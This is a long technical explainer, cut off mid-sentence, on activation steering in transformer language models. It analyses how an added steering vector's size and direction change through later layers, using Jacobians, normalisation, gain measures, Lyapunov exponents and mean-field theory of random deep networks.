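# Predicting how far activation steering reaches from how signals travel through a network's layers

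## What is activation steering, and what does it mean for it to reach the output?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording its prompt. While the model processes a text, someone adds a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text partway through the computation. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered numbers. Researchers have used the technique to make models more truthful, to switch refusals on and off, and to shift the topic or sentiment of what they write. Its results range from very good to no effect, and one possible reason is how the model's later layers transform the added vector on its way to the output.

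### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stack in a way that has become standard. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Inside a block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after block $\ell$:

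$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

At any depth, then, the stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. This is useful for steering because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later block writes something that cancels it. They also saw hints that some parts of the network do cancel earlier content this way.

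After the last block, the output layer rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if the logit for "London" after "Big Ben is located in" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", and every other token has negligible probability, then London has a probability of 0.88 and Paris 0.12.

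### Adding a vector

To steer this model towards Paris, one can collect some prompts whose answer is Paris and some whose answer is London, and record the residual stream at one layer for each prompt. The average for the Paris prompts minus the average for the London prompts gives a direction, "Paris minus London". A vector built like this is a difference of means, and a vector that someone adds to the stream to change behaviour is a steering vector. The addition itself is one line:

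$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Steering adds $\alpha$ times the vector to the activation at layer $\ell$, where $\ell$ is called the injection layer and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it in the direction opposite to the vector.

Billa (2026) ran nearly this experiment on Gemma-2-2B in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Adding the vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, halfway through the network, had no effect.

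The number of examples used to make a steering vector varies a lot. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) needed only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 300 training examples for each behaviour. Each example contains the same question twice, followed once by the answer that shows the behaviour (sycophancy, say) and once by the answer that does not.

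Strengths are hard to compare across layers or studies because raw vectors differ in length, and a strength of 5 gives a much bigger push with a long vector than with a short one. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, deliberately keeps the raw length so that the data determine the scale that $\alpha$ multiplies.

### What a Jacobian records

Blocks are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes exactly what they do to every possible addition. For small changes one matrix comes close. This is the Jacobian, $J$. If $u$ is a small change to the stream at one layer, the resulting change at a later layer is approximately $Ju$. Each column of $J$ records where a one-unit change in one coordinate ends up. For a single token in Gemma-2-2B the matrix has 2,304 rows and 2,304 columns, but two of each are enough to show how it behaves:

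$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a block that keeps the stream as it is and adds twice the second coordinate to the first. What happens to a change depends on its direction:

- $(1, 0)$ comes out as $(1, 0)$, untouched.
- $(0, 1)$ comes out as $(2, 1)$. Its length has grown from 1 to 2.24, and it now points mostly along the first coordinate.
- $(-2, 1)$ comes out as $(0, 1)$. Its length has fallen from 2.24 to 1.

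So this block amplifies some changes and damps others. The largest singular value of $J$ is the greatest factor by which it multiplies the length of any change, and the smallest is the least. Here the largest is 2.41, for changes along $(0.38, 0.92)$, and the smallest is 0.41, for changes along $(0.92, -0.38)$. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses the largest singular value of each block's Jacobian to measure how strongly the block can stretch a change. For a steering vector, this value is only an upper bound, since the vector may point far from the direction that is stretched most.

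The Jacobian approximation also requires the change to be small, and steering vectors often aren't. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that its vectors, at the strengths that produced an effect, were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models. A Jacobian calculated at the original activation may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

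### Three senses of reach

When someone says that a steering vector "reaches" the output, they could mean any of these:

1. **Size.** How large is the change by the time it arrives at a later layer?
2. **Direction.** Which way does it point there?
3. **Behaviour.** Does the model's output change as intended?

The answers can differ, even in two dimensions. Suppose the output layer after the block above computes the Paris logit minus the London logit as twice the second coordinate minus the first. The change $(0, 1)$ arrives as $(2, 1)$, more than twice as long as it started, but adds $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$ to the difference, so the probability of Paris stays at 0.12. Increasing the strength of this vector doesn't help, because it adds zero at any strength. The change $(-2, 1)$ arrives as $(0, 1)$, less than half its original length, but adds 2 to the difference, which raises the probability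 of Paris from 0.12 to 0.50.

Something similar happens in real models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared a task's own steering vector with four other vectors of the same length in a Llama model. The task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while the other four ranged from −0.316 to 0.085, so length alone did not determine the effect. How much the effect depended on direction differed between the two models tested.

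Size seems the easiest of the three to measure. The absolute gain is the length of the change at the later layer divided by its length where it was added. This ratio needs to be compared with the growth of the residual stream, which usually gets longer with depth, so a change that keeps the same length becomes a smaller part of the whole.

Direction is harder to judge because there is no obvious "right" direction for the change to keep. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in set of axes. Each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix. (The logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to an intermediate activation, assumes that the activation is already lined up.) If a "Paris" vector turns as it passes through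 the layers, the angle alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the vector has drifted away from the concept or the later blocks have converted it into the form that the output layer needs.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning at different layers and compared the average shifts they caused at the top of the network. The shift from steering at the last layer had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the shifts from steering at other layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The study concludes that steering at different layers works through different mechanisms. If that is right, the direction of the final shift from one successful vector is a poor standard for judging another.

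Behaviour is what the person steering cares about, and an average can flatter it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, summarises evidence that a vector which works on average can do nothing for some prompts and push others the wrong way. High strengths can also degrade the text. A success rate for the target behaviour will not reveal everything else that moved, so researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, as well. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

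$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $x$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If steering moves the probabilities of London and Paris from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.50 each, the divergence is 0.43 with the steered distribution as $P$ and 0.33 with the two swapped, so the order matters. The divergence measures the intended change when the prompt is a question about Big Ben, but a side effect when it is a request to sort a list. Billa calculates it on 50 prompts unrelated to the target and treats it as collateral damage.

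### Choosing a layer and a strength

At present, people mostly find a good injection layer and strength by trial and error. In Hundia and colleagues' setup, a full search over 22 layers and 5 strengths would take 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model, or 1,650 runs for the five behaviours and three models in their multiple-choice tests. Free-text answers take more work to score than multiple-choice ones, because a person or program has to read and grade the output of every run.

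The best layer for steering one behavior in one model may not be the best for another behavior or model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) lists the best layers for its own kind of steering vector. For refusal, they were layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. For sentiment, they were layers 21, 16 and 15 in the same three models, respectively.

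A low-effort alternative is to choose the layer by convention. Turner and colleagues wrote that steering works best at the middle layers, and many people have followed them. But when Turner and colleagues tried a vector for the topic of weddings at each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, it worked best at layer 6. *Steering Awareness* adds its vectors about two-thirds of the way up, citing earlier work. Either rule may work for a particular behaviour, but the London-to-Paris vector that failed in Gemma-2-2B was added at layer 13, the middle layer.

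Steering can fail even at a layer where the model already holds the relevant information. Billa also trained a simple classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, and it told the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Steering at the early layers still did not change the probability of the target token. Explaining a result like this requires looking at the layers above the injection.

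### Two lines of research

The mathematics for doing so is older than steering. In 2016 Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that two nearby inputs to a deep network with random weights draw together or move apart depending on how widely the weights and biases vary. They used the Jacobian to calculate the typical stretching per layer. Later that year Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how many layers a signal can survive, and showed that such networks can be trained only if they are not much deeper than that. This work aimed to make deep networks trainable, and steering developed separately. Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to nudge a model's activations as it wrote, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for steering vectors by gradient descent,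 adjusting each vector step by step. In 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that plain subtraction was enough to produce a steering vector, while Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues developed related methods. Most of these researchers' effort went into finding a good vector, and they left the rest to the network. By 2026 the two areas of research had begun to overlap. Farid applied the older tools to trained language models, and Billa measured how strongly later layers amplify small random changes in the same models that the steering experiments used. The 2016 theory does not fit steering perfectly, because it describes random changes in random networks, while steering adds a carefully chosen vector to a trained one.

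## How does an added vector change as it passes through the layers?

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a steering vector remains in the stream after each block. The vector also alters the block's input, which changes what the block adds. The next block reads both the original vector and this change, so calculating how far the vector reaches requires tracking both.

### From one block to many

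Let $f_k$ stand for what block $k$ adds, so that $h_k = h_{k-1} + f_k(h_{k-1})$. Run the model twice on the same prompt, the second time with a small extra vector $u$ in the stream just before this block. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves

$$u + f_k(h_{k-1}+u) - f_k(h_{k-1}) \approx u + A_k u = (I + A_k)\,u$$

Here $A_k$ is the Jacobian of the block's own addition, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The Jacobian of the whole block is the sum of the two. For example, the two-coordinate block that adds twice the second coordinate to the first splits like this:

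$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output of one block is the input of the next, so the matrices multiply. If someone adds $\alpha v$ after block $\ell$ of a model with $L$ blocks, the change at the top is

$$\delta h_L \approx (I + A_L)(I + A_{L-1}) \cdots (I + A_{\ell+1})\,\alpha v$$

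The rightmost matrix acts first. Each $A_k$ depends on the activations that the prompt produces, so the same vector is multiplied by a different product on every prompt. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show where this dependence comes from in the multilayer perceptron. Most current models use a gated version, which computes two sets of numbers from the stream and multiplies them together. A small change in the stream alters both sets, and the effect of each alteration depends on the current values of the other set. Their formula also leaves out a remainder that grows with the square of the change, so doubling the steering strength doubles the predicted response but roughly quadruples the remainder.

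The remainder hardly matters for small enough changes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made small changes of various sizes around one token in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The size of the change measured in the middle layers grew as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give a power of 1. Most steering vectors are far larger than these changes.

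### Direct and indirect paths

Multiplying out the product for two blocks gives four terms:

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

The term $I$ is the direct path, on which the vector arrives unchanged. The other terms are indirect paths, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the first and second blocks' responses to the vector, and $A_2 A_1$ is the second block's response to that of the first.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) expands the product this way for any number of blocks. A path can go through a block or around it, so each extra block doubles the number of paths. There are 16 paths with 4 blocks still to come and 8,192 with 13, and in both cases only one path is direct, going around every block. Billa's London-to-Paris vector worked at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, with roughly 4 blocks still to come, and failed at layer 13, with roughly 13.

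Paths can cancel, so their number is a poor predictor of their combined effect. Suppose the first block is the one above, and the second removes any change in the first coordinate. For the vector $(0, 1)$, the direct path delivers $(0, 1)$. The first block's response is $(2, 0)$, and the second block's response to that is $(-2, 0)$. The total is $(0, 1)$, the same as the original vector. Later blocks can also cancel the direct path's term, so the added vector may not remain in the total even though no block has transformed that term.

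The division into direct and indirect holds at any strength, even where the Jacobian fails. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows the steered stream block by block and adds up everything that the later blocks write, a sum it labels $R(\alpha)$. The change at the top is then exactly

$$\delta h_L = \alpha v + R(\alpha) - R(0)$$

The first term grows linearly with the steering strength, so any bending, saturation or reversal in the final stream must come from $R$.

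The size of the indirect part depends on the network. In networks of feedforward blocks with random weights, Everett found that the direct path stayed important as long as each block normalised its own input. After 384 such blocks, all the paths that pass through exactly one block added up to only 2.4 times the size of the direct path. Because this result comes from random weights, the indirect part has to be measured separately in trained models.

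The direct path also stays at one token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how a small change at one token shifts the final stream there and, through attention, at every later token. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its token position as well as its layer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) adds vectors only at image tokens while the model processes the prompt, so their whole effect on later answer tokens is indirect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds an honesty vector at every token during generation, so each prediction has a direct path.

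Jaca and colleagues separate two ways that attention responds to a change. With the attention weights held fixed, a token passes on part of the change to the tokens that attend to it. The change also alters the weights, so that tokens collect information from different places. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculates 1,000 exact Jacobians per layer, but they include neither the transfer between tokens nor the change in attention weights. The paper passes one token's activation at a time through an isolated copy of the block, where the token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

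### Why the same vector counts for less in a large stream

Before a block uses the stream, it normalises it. In most current models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square. For an activation $x$ made of $n$ numbers, and leaving aside some learned scaling factors for the moment,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. The result always has length $\sqrt{n}$, which is 48 in Gemma-2-2B, however long the activation was.

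Now add a small change $u$. Split it into a part of length $s$ along $x$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to $x$. To a first approximation only the part along $x$ alters the length, so the new length is $\|x\| + s$. Dividing by it gives

$$\sqrt{n}\,\frac{x+u}{\|x+u\|} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|x\| + s}\,u_\perp \approx \sqrt{n}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|x\|}\,u_\perp$$

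The first term on the right is the original normalised activation, so the second is the change that the block receives. Jaca and colleagues and Everett write the same result as a matrix:

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of the change that is parallel to the activation. The fraction in front shrinks the rest in proportion to the activation's length.

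For example, the activation $(30, 40)$ has length 50. Adding $(3, 4)$ makes it longer without turning it, so the normalised activation stays the same. Adding $(-4, 3)$, which is just as long but at right angles to the activation, moves the normalised activation by 0.14. If the activation is $(120, 160)$, with length 200, adding $(-4, 3)$ moves the normalised activation by only 0.035.

The indirect paths therefore tend to weaken as the stream grows. The change carried by the direct path keeps its full length until the normalisation in the output layer, where the same formula applies. Jaca and colleagues point out that the parallel part of a change also stays in the stream, even though the next block can't respond to it. Later blocks can respond to it, because the next block's output slightly changes the stream's direction, so that part is no longer exactly parallel.

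All this assumes that the model normalises only the copy of the stream that a block reads, as most models now do. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition. Everett notes that in that design every path, including the one around the block, goes through the normalisation.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple explanation for why streams grow. If $L$ blocks write independent random vectors of length 1, their sum has a typical length of $\sqrt{L}$. For the next block to have about as much influence as everything before it, it must also write a vector of about that length. Block outputs therefore get larger with depth, which makes the stream grow even faster. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that activations often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers.

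The learned scaling factors offset some of this. After dividing by the root mean square, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a number fixed in training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian with these factors included, and they also multiply the response to a change. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 pretrained models and found that the factors grow with depth, most clearly in front of the multilayer perceptron. In Llama-2-7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same upward trend. A later block may therefore respond more to a steering vector than one would expect from the stream's length alone. But a factor shared by all coordinates enlarges the whole input equally, so a vector that made up 2.5% of the input before the multiplication still makes up 2.5% after it.

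Activation length also varies between tokens in the same layer. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* shows that a very long activation at one token reduces the gradient that flows back through it during training. Gradients travel backward through the same Jacobian that carries an added vector forward, so a steering vector added at such a token should have a weak indirect effect.

### Absolute and relative gain

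Suppose we add a steering vector of length 5 to a stream of length 50, a change 10% as long as the stream. Each of the next ten blocks stretches the change by 3%, which brings it to $5 \times 1.03^{10} \approx 6.7$. Over the same ten blocks the stream grows to 200, so the change has grown but is now only 3.4% as long as the stream.

The two gains describe these two comparisons. With $\delta h$ for the change and $m$ for the later layer,

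$$G_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\|\delta h_m\|}{\|\delta h_\ell\|}, \qquad G_{\text{rel}} = G_{\text{abs}} \bigg/ \frac{\|h_m\|}{\|h_\ell\|}$$

In the example, the absolute gain is 1.34 and the relative gain is $1.34 / 4 \approx 0.34$. Depending on which gain is used, one could reasonably report that the network amplified the vector or that it damped it to about a third.

The relative gain is usually the better guide to what the next block receives, because normalisation divides the stream by its length. If the change is at right angles to the stream at both ends, it turns the activation by 5.7 degrees where it enters and by only 1.9 degrees ten blocks later. The exception is when a few coordinates account for most of the stream's length. Srivastava and Kanan cite evidence of single activations more than 3,000 times larger than the mean. If the learned scaling factors for those coordinates are small,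 the coordinates make up less of the block's input than the raw length suggests, and the steering vector makes up more.

### Gain depends on direction

"The gain of a block" can mean at least three numbers: the largest singular value of its Jacobian, the typical gain for a random direction, or the gain for the steering vector someone wants to use. Jaca and colleagues report the first along with the mean squared gain for random directions, which they calculate by summing the squared entries of the Jacobian and dividing by the width of the stream. The square root of that mean is the typical gain.

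In a wide network these can be very far apart. Take a stream with 2,304 coordinates and a block that stretches one direction tenfold while leaving everything at right angles to it alone:

| Direction of the change | Gain |
|---|---|
| The stretched direction | 10 |
| Cosine of 0.5 with it | 5.07 |
| Cosine of 0.1 with it | 1.41 |
| Random (root mean square) | 1.02 |

A random vector in so many dimensions hardly overlaps with any particular direction, so tests with random vectors would barely detect the stretching. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations and may overlap much more with the stretched direction. The average gain for random vectors could then badly underestimate the gain for a difference-of-means vector.

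The largest gain of several blocks together depends on whether they stretch the same directions. If one block doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next block does the reverse, each has a largest gain of 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. If both double the first coordinate, the largest gain of the pair is 4. Farid measures this with $\kappa$, the logarithm of the whole stack's largest gain divided by the sum of the logarithms of the separate blocks' largest gains. It equals 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

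Averaging over prompts can also hide an added vector's effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) distinguishes directions that a model transforms similarly across contexts from directions that it transforms differently. Suppose a model turns $v$ into $w$ on half of all prompts and into $-w$ on the other half. The average Jacobian then sends $v$ to zero, even though $v$ has an effect as large as $w$ on every prompt.

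### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Gains multiply from layer to layer, so their logarithms add, and it is convenient to quote the average logarithm per layer. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, do this for the direction of greatest stretching. Over $K$ layers with Jacobians $J_1$ to $J_K$, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

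$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K} \ln \sigma_{\max}(J_K \cdots J_1)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the product. An exponent of 0.03 means that the most stretched change grows by about 3% per layer on average. A negative exponent means that every small change ends up shorter.

The same average works for a single steering vector, with that vector's gain in place of the largest one. In the ten-block example, it is $\ln(1.34)/10 \approx 0.03$. Farid also uses a relative version for each block, which subtracts the logarithm of the stream's growth. In the example, this gives $(\ln 1.34 - \ln 4)/10 \approx -0.11$, so the sign of the exponent depends on whether the gain is absolute or relative to the stream's growth.

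The idea comes from chaos theory, where the steps are moments in time and the exponent is usually taken in the limit as $K$ goes to infinity. Storm and colleagues cite a theorem that the exponent then converges to a value that does not depend on the starting point. Farid notes that language models have only between 6 and about 100 layers. Each layer also has its own weights, so the average cannot be continued over more steps of the same network until it settles. The theorem therefore does not provide a single number that covers all prompts, which would be very useful for steering.

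In a network of finite depth, the exponent depends on the input. Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits and calculated the exponent for each image. It was very small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster of images, and much larger between clusters. If language models behave similarly, an exponent measured on one set of prompts may not apply to a steering vector used on another set.

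### Predictions for steering

The derivation leads to several predictions that experiments can test:

1. Early injection should have more variable effects than late injection. The change passes through more blocks, and each can amplify it, damp it or divert it.
2. Late injection should act mainly through the direct path. Few blocks remain to respond, so a vector that does not already point towards the intended tokens should do little, even if a similar vector works lower down.
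3. A fixed strength should be a different dose at each layer. A vector of length 5 is 10% of a stream of length 50 but 2.5% of a stream of length 200.
4. Of two equally long vectors at the same layer, the one more nearly parallel to the activation should have less effect on the next block.
5. Gains measured with random changes should be unreliable for a particular steering vector, unless that vector happens to behave like a random one.

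The first prediction is about how much the effect of an early injection varies, not how strong it is. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) observes that a longer product of Jacobians offers more opportunities for uneven scaling, rotation and distortion that varies between samples. None of these has to make the effect larger. In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive the product for a model that generates audio and warn that it does not prove early layers are more sensitive. Switching off any of the first three layers in their model did have a consistently large effect on the output, whereas Billa's early injections in Gemma-2-2B had no effect on the target token. Switching off a layer is a different intervention from adding a vector, but the equations are compatible with either result.

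Some evidence suggests that later blocks change the direction of early vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* compared the shift that an early steering vector caused at each later layer with the vector trained for that layer. The cosine similarity dropped quickly with distance, until the two were nearly at right angles. This would be expected if the blocks had changed the early vector's direction. However, vectors trained separately at different layers could be nearly at right angles to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the direction changed. Comparing the shift at each layer with the original vector would be a more direct test.

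The second prediction is the easiest to check, because at the last layer there are no blocks left and only the output layer remains. For a small addition there, the change in the logits is

$$\delta z \approx W_U\,\Gamma\,J_{\text{norm}}\,\alpha v$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\Gamma$ contains the learned scaling factors of the final RMSNorm. Anyone can calculate this without a steered run. Further down, the gap between this estimate and the measured change in the logits shows how much the indirect paths contributed. Everett cites evidence that the deep blocks of trained models have Jacobians close to the identity, which would keep the gap small over the last several layers.

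The third prediction complicates every layer sweep, because moving the injection to a later layer both leaves fewer blocks above it and adds the vector to longer activations. People usually recalculate a difference-of-means vector at each layer, so it changes too, which can partly offset the growth in the activations. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* sets the strength as a multiple of the average activation length at the injection layer, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth that long at any layer. *How to train your model organism* similarly uses the median length at layer 19, and it settled on a strength of 1 because higher strengths often produced incoherent text. If a layer sweep uses units like these, differences between layers must come from the vectors' directions or from what the remaining blocks do with them, rather than from the vectors' relative length.

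## What does the theory of random deep networks predict?

Calculating the gain of a steering vector from a product of Jacobians requires the weights of a particular model. Mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, replaces those weights with random numbers. It assumes that the network is very wide and calculates what happens on average to a change in the activations. The result describes a network before training, so it is at most a baseline for steering.

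### Two recursions

Poole and colleagues studied a plain deep network with no residual stream, in which each layer's output replaces the previous one. With $N$ neurons per layer, neuron $i$ of layer $\ell$ receives

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(a_j^{\ell-1}) + b_i$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The weights are random with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Each $a_i$ is a sum of many independent terms, so the values in a wide layer follow a bell curve centred on zero. Only its variance $q$ can differ from layer to layer, and it follows a simple recursion:

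$$q_\ell = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi\big(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\,g\big)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a standard normal variable $g$. A similar recursion tracks the correlation between the activations that two different inputs produce. In tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, both recursions matched simulations closely. The variance settled at a fixed value $q^*$ within about 4 layers, while the correlation took about 20 layers to settle.

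A small change to an activation is a special case of two inputs that are almost the same. If $u$ is the change at one layer, neuron $i$ of the next layer receives an extra $\sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(a_j)\,u_j$. Squaring this and averaging over the random weights removes the cross terms, because the weights are independent with mean zero. On average, then, one layer multiplies the squared size of the change by

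$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'\big(\sqrt{q^*}\,g\big)^2\right]$$

$\chi$ is the weight variance times the average squared slope of the nonlinearity. For example, in a tanh network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1.95$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$, the average squared slope is about 0.51, which makes $\chi$ equal to 1. Larger weights amplify a change more, but they also push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where the slope is close to zero.

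### Order, chaos and the edge

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Changes shrink, and any two inputs end up with the same activations. With $\chi = 0.9$, twenty layers multiply the squared size of a change by $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and its size by about 0.35. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where small changes grow. With $\chi = 1.1$, twenty layers multiply the size by about 2.6. The growth stops when the original and changed activations settle at a fixed correlation below 1. The boundary at $\chi = 1$ is called the edge of chaos.

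Schoenholz and colleagues defined a depth scale for the ordered phase, $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$, which is the number of layers over which the squared size falls to about 37% of its starting value. It is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and 99.5 layers for $\chi = 0.99$, and it becomes infinite at the edge. Gradients follow the same rule backward through the layers. They vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one, which is why people who wanted to train deep networks cared about the edge.

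Even at the edge, a change that only makes the activation longer or shorter fades within a few layers in a tanh network, because $q$ returns to $q^*$. In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) therefore use a parallel susceptibility for changes that rescale the activation and a perpendicular susceptibility for changes perpendicular to it. The perpendicular susceptibility is $\chi$.

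Large changes also fare worse than small ones. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes $\varepsilon$ for 1 minus the correlation of two inputs. At the edge it shrinks with depth as

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1 + \kappa\,\varepsilon_0\,\ell}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the curvature of the nonlinearity. Suppose $\kappa = 0.2$. After 24 layers, a starting value of 0.5 has fallen to 0.15, but a starting value of 0.05 has only fallen to 0.04. A tenfold difference has become less than fourfold. For the same reason, one should be careful about extrapolating from tiny changes to steering vectors. In *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*, Singh and Singh (2026) found that at the edge the variance of the first derivative stays constant with depth while that of the second grows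 linearly. The Jacobian approximation ignores the second derivative, so it gets worse with depth even when the gain is exactly 1.

### Averages and individual networks

The recursions are exact only for infinitely wide networks. At finite width, the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs varies randomly around $\chi$, which makes the average misleading. In Caesar's example, each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The squared distance averaged over many networks stays constant, but in most networks it falls by about 1% every two layers. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the average from falling.

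Finite width matters a lot in narrow, deep networks. Caesar calculated the squared gradient 96 layers below the output of a tanh network with 64 neurons per layer. At the infinite-width edge, the median was 0.08 of its value at the output, instead of the 1 that mean-field theory predicts. Language models are much wider relative to their depth. With Caesar's values for the same kind of network, 26 layers of 2,304 neurons would lower the typical squared size of a change by only about 2%, and its size would vary by about 11% from one random network to another. If a language model's gain is very different from the mean-field value, finite width is unlikely to be the main reason.

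### What residual connections alter

In a residual network, a small change $u$ comes out of a block as $u + Au$. With random weights, the block's response $Au$ points in a random direction relative to $u$, so on average the squared lengths add:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u + Au\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|Au\|^2$$

Each block multiplies the average squared size of a change by 1 plus a positive term. A random residual network therefore has no phase in which this average falls, although the change can still shrink relative to the stream.

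How fast the change grows depends on the architecture. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked this out for networks without normalisation:

| | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the stream | Proportional to depth | Exponential in depth |
| Squared size of a small change | Exponential in the square root of depth | Exponential in depth |
| Correlation of two inputs | Approaches its limit polynomially | Approaches its limit polynomially |

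ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last row is the basis for the claim that residual networks stay near the edge of chaos. In a plain network away from the edge, the correlation between two inputs approaches its limit exponentially fast, and after a few dozen layers little remains of their original relation. A polynomial approach is so slow that a network of ordinary depth never gets close to the limit.

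With the variances Yang and Schoenholz used, each block of the ReLU network multiplies the squared size of a small change by about 2.27, and their simulations overflowed after around 100 layers. But the stream's squared length grows by almost the same factor, so the relative gain stays close to 1.

Transformers normalise the input to each block, which slows the growth. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, let the strength $\mu$ of the residual connection vary from 0 to 1 in normalised networks, and found a depth scale of

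$$\xi = \frac{1}{\left|\ln\!\left[(1-\mu^2)\,r + \mu^2\right]\right|}$$

where $r$ depends on the nonlinearity and the variances. If $r = 0.8$, the depth scale is 4.5 layers with no residual connection and 26 layers with $\mu = 0.9$. At $\mu = 1$, the value that transformers use, $r$ drops out and the depth scale is infinite. A plain network needs its variances tuned to reach the edge, but this one is there for any variances.

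A toy calculation shows what happens instead of exponential growth. With normalised inputs, every block adds a random vector of about the same length, so the squared length of the stream is proportional to $\ell$. A block's squared response to a change then falls as $1/\ell$, because of the division by the stream's length. With suitable units, each block multiplies the squared size of the change by $1 + 1/\ell$. From layer 8 to layer 31, this gives

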